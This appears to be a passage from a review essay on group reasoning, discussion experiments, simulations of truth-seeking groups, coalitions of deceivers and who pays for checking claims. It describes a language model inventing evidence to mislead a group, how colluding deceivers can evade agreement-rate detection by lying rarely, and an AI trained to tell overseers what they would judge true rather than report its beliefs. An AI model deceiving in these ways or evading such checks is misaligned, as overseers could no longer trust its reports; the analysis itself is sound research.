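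In three experiments, people did much better on such tasks in groups than alone:

| Experiment | Correct when working alone | Correct in groups |
|---|---|---|
| Moshman and Geil (1998) | 9% | 70% |
| Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) | 9% | 50% |
| Mercier and colleagues (2016) | 20% | 63% |

Voting could not have produced these results. If six people each have a 9% chance of solving the puzzle and work independently, a majority of them will be right less than once in a thousand times. The chance that at least one of them solves it is 43%, so that is how often the group would be right if anyone who found the answer always convinced the others. Pesonen cites evidence that groups are right more often than this, and concludes that the correct answer often emerges in the discussion itself.

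Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), tested whether groups simply follow their most confident member, who happens to be right. They gave people who were working alone arguments against their own answers, and many switched to the correct answer although they had no confident speaker to follow. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (2017), found that a correct but counter-intuitive answer spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers. Most simulated agents also share only their answers.

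Methods other than discussion can work too. *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, the 2007 study by Maciejovsky and Budescu, also had people compete in auctions based on the selection task, and they learned as much as others did from ordinary group discussion. The study attributes this to pooled information and feedback from payoffs. Because that feedback is an outside check, auctions can't replace discussion in a group that lacks such a check. Discussion also has less of an advantage on some other tasks. In one experiment, a simulated vote that weighted each member's answer by their confidence was as accurate as the decisions of real groups.

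A few simulations include arguments. Pesonen describes one by Borg and colleagues (2018), in which agents explore rival theories and gradually discover objections and replies to them. When agents shared more of their findings, they mostly settled on the best theory faster and more reliably, whereas more sharing made the researchers in Zollman's model less reliable. But in small groups with many links, agents who shared only what supported their own theory sometimes led the group to a wrong one. In a simulation by Frey and Šešelja (2020), criticism removed the trade-off between speed and reliability. Pesonen objects that criticism in this model always pointed towards the truth, while real criticism can be as misleading as real evidence.

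### When arguments are hard to check

The selection task suits discussion unusually well. Once someone explains why the 7 matters, anyone can confirm the explanation by thinking about four cards, without trusting the speaker. Pesonen notes that the evidence that discussion helps is strongest for problems like this, where people can demonstrate the answer.

Most arguments rest on some claims that the listener cannot check. A juror may follow every step of "the witness saw the defendant's car at nine, so the defendant was in town" and still have to decide whether to believe the witness. The argument has only moved the problem of trust from the conclusion to a premise. Deceivers can exploit this, because a valid argument can rest on a false premise. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, one language model that could invent evidence cut a group's accuracy by more than half.

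Whether discussion helps also depends on who takes part. Pesonen draws on a theory by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber that people evolved the ability to reason in order to persuade others and to evaluate what others tell them. This would explain why people are poor at finding faults in their own arguments but good at finding them in arguments whose conclusions they reject. Group members who disagree correct one another, but when all the members think alike, nobody looks for faults, and giving reasons may only make everyone more certain. Members who differ too much may fail to understand or trust one another. A simulation would need to represent these biases to predict when a real discussion will help.

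### Coalitions of deceivers

Methods for combining reports usually assume that the sources are independent, as *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* does explicitly. Deceivers who plan their lies together violate this assumption.

The methods described earlier for detecting a cartel flag members who agree with one another too often. They work against members who coordinate all the time, but a coalition can evade them by coordinating only rarely. If three members of a group of five answer 199 questions honestly and independently, then tell the same lie on the 200th, they will win the majority vote on that question. The lie changes the rate at which any two of them agree by at most half a percentage point, while chance alone typically moves that rate by three or four points, so no analysis of agreement rates could pick them out.

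Theorems about Byzantine members offer the best protection because they hold however the deceivers conspire, but the group must know the maximum number of deceivers in advance. Influence limits also cap the damage without identifying anyone, provided the true answers become known. Neither approach explains how a coalition forms, how it recruits honest members, or when one conspirator would do better to betray the rest. Researchers could use simulations to study these questions, but the simulated deceivers usually follow a fixed rule written by the designer. Enßlin and colleagues came closer with their reputation game, in which some liars began to benefit from one another's lies without planning to cooperate.

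### Who pays for checking?

In most simulations, evidence arrives on its own or takes no time or money to collect. In real groups, someone has to spend time or money to check a claim, and everyone else can use the result. Zollman notes that exploring an option that may turn out to be worse is a public good in this sense. People who consider only their own interests will therefore explore too little.

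For example, suppose ten people would each gain 1 unit from knowing whether a report is true, but whoever checks it gives up 3 units. If one person checked, the group would gain 7 units overall, but the checker would lose a net 2, so nobody volunteers.

Even if a check would be worth the effort for a member working alone, each member of a group may leave it to the others. Suppose the burden of checking offsets half of the benefit each member gets from the answer. If all members check at random with the same probability, there is one value of that probability at which nobody could do better by changing their own. At that value, a group of two leaves the report unchecked 25% of the time, and a group of ten 46% of the time. The teams of language models that Srinivasan and colleagues studied also did less testing than single agents, although those agents had no such burden to avoid.

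Real people may check more than this calculation predicts. Zollman reports an experiment in which participants could pay for private evidence before announcing an opinion. They bought it too often, which suggests that they overvalued their own evidence. This mistake could benefit a group by adding independent evidence. But participants were buying evidence for themselves, not auditing a colleague's claim, so the experiment does not show whether members would pay to expose a deceiver.

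### Questions whose answers never come out

A group can estimate its members' competence from how often they agree if their errors are independent, and it can limit the damage from liars if it eventually learns the true answers. If neither condition holds, it may try to train or reward members for honesty on the questions it can check, and hope they remain honest on the rest.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that eliciting what an AI system knows cannot be guaranteed to work. They distinguish truthfulness, giving true answers, from honesty, reporting what one believes.

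In one example, developers train a system to answer questions about the weather. They can check its answers about temperature, rainfall and wind, but have no measurements of sunshine. Training could produce an honest system that reports its own best guess about everything, or a system that gives whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. The two systems give the same answers and earn the same rewards on every question that the developers can check correctly. They may differ only on questions like those about sunshine. So no training method that relies only on the system's behaviour can be certain to produce the honest system, even if all the feedback is correct.

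The reasoning also applies to groups of people who reward members for answers that pass a check. A member who has learned to say what colleagues will accept can have a perfect record and still mislead them about anything they do not check. However, the theorem rules out only certainty. It does not show that such training usually fails, and it does not rule out methods that use evidence other than behaviour, such as examining the system's internal workings.

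Sometimes a group can make an uncheckable question checkable. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which is too faint to see with the naked eye. Astronomers inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846, Johann Galle looked through a telescope and found it about one degree from the predicted place. Until then, an astronomer who made up a position could have been as convincing as one who had calculated it. A group may therefore gain more from a new instrument than from a better rule for weighing testimony.

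### What can a simulation establish?

The main criticism of these simulations is that their results depend on artificial settings that few people have compared with real groups. Changing one detail can reverse the practical advice. Zollman's survey gives an example from models of how news spreads. Groups of friends who all know one another slow a claim down if people believe it as soon as one contact tells them, because the friends keep telling people who have already heard, but speed it up if people wait to hear it from two contacts. A designer who wanted to slow down a rumour would need to know which kind of listener the network contained, and researchers still disagree about which kind is more common on social media. The Zollman effect is similarly sensitive to its settings.

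According to Zollman, researchers can test a model's assumptions about individuals or its predictions about the group. Two experiments that tested assumptions found that many people adopt the majority opinion among their contacts, as a common model assumes, instead of reasoning by Bayes' rule. Tests of group predictions have given mixed results. In one, people in a network of small clusters with a few long-distance links made smaller errors than people who could all see one another's estimates. This contradicts the averaging model, which predicts that the fully linked group will be among the best.

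A model can predict a group's behaviour correctly for the wrong reasons, so a correct prediction does not confirm the model's assumptions about individuals. Zollman concedes that modellers often have to guess how people behave and that many predictions about groups remain untested.

Zollman defends simulations by arguing that they can answer questions that experiments cannot. Experimenters cannot rearrange the friendships of ten thousand people, or remove participants' confirmation bias, to see what would change. A model can also disprove a general claim with a single counterexample. For example, the theory of information cascades shows that perfectly rational people can produce fads and financial bubbles, which many people suppose must come from irrational thinking. The theory does not show that the people in any actual bubble were rational.

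*Rationality* (2014) illustrates the difference between showing that something can happen and showing how often it does. Its agents hold beliefs about several linked facts, and for each possible state of the world, they adopt the majority view among agents whose beliefs are close enough to their own. An agent that starts with consistent beliefs can end up with inconsistent ones, for the same reason that majority voting can produce inconsistent group judgments in the discursive dilemma.

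Earlier calculations with the model put the chance of such an inconsistency below 2% per step in all but trivial cases. But suppose three detectives know that one of three suspects is guilty, and each is certain it is a different one. If they all adopt the majority view of each suspect, they will conclude that nobody did it. The chance of inconsistency therefore depends on the group's initial opinions, which researchers would have to measure for a real group. *Rationality* presents simulations as a way to connect theories of how people should reason with data on how they do, and notes that simulations may support practical advice if researchers can link the models' settings to real quantities.

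Modellers can gain some confidence in a result by checking whether different models reproduce it. Zollman compares three models in which groups polarise, including Olsson's and the bounded confidence model. They differ in almost every detail, but in all three, people form camps that trust their own members and distrust or ignore outsiders. In Olsson's model, this happens because agents try to learn who is reliable, while in the other two, the designers assume that people listen less to those who disagree with them. The three results are therefore not independent evidence that real groups polarise for this reason, because all three models could be wrong if people do not lose trust in those who disagree with them.
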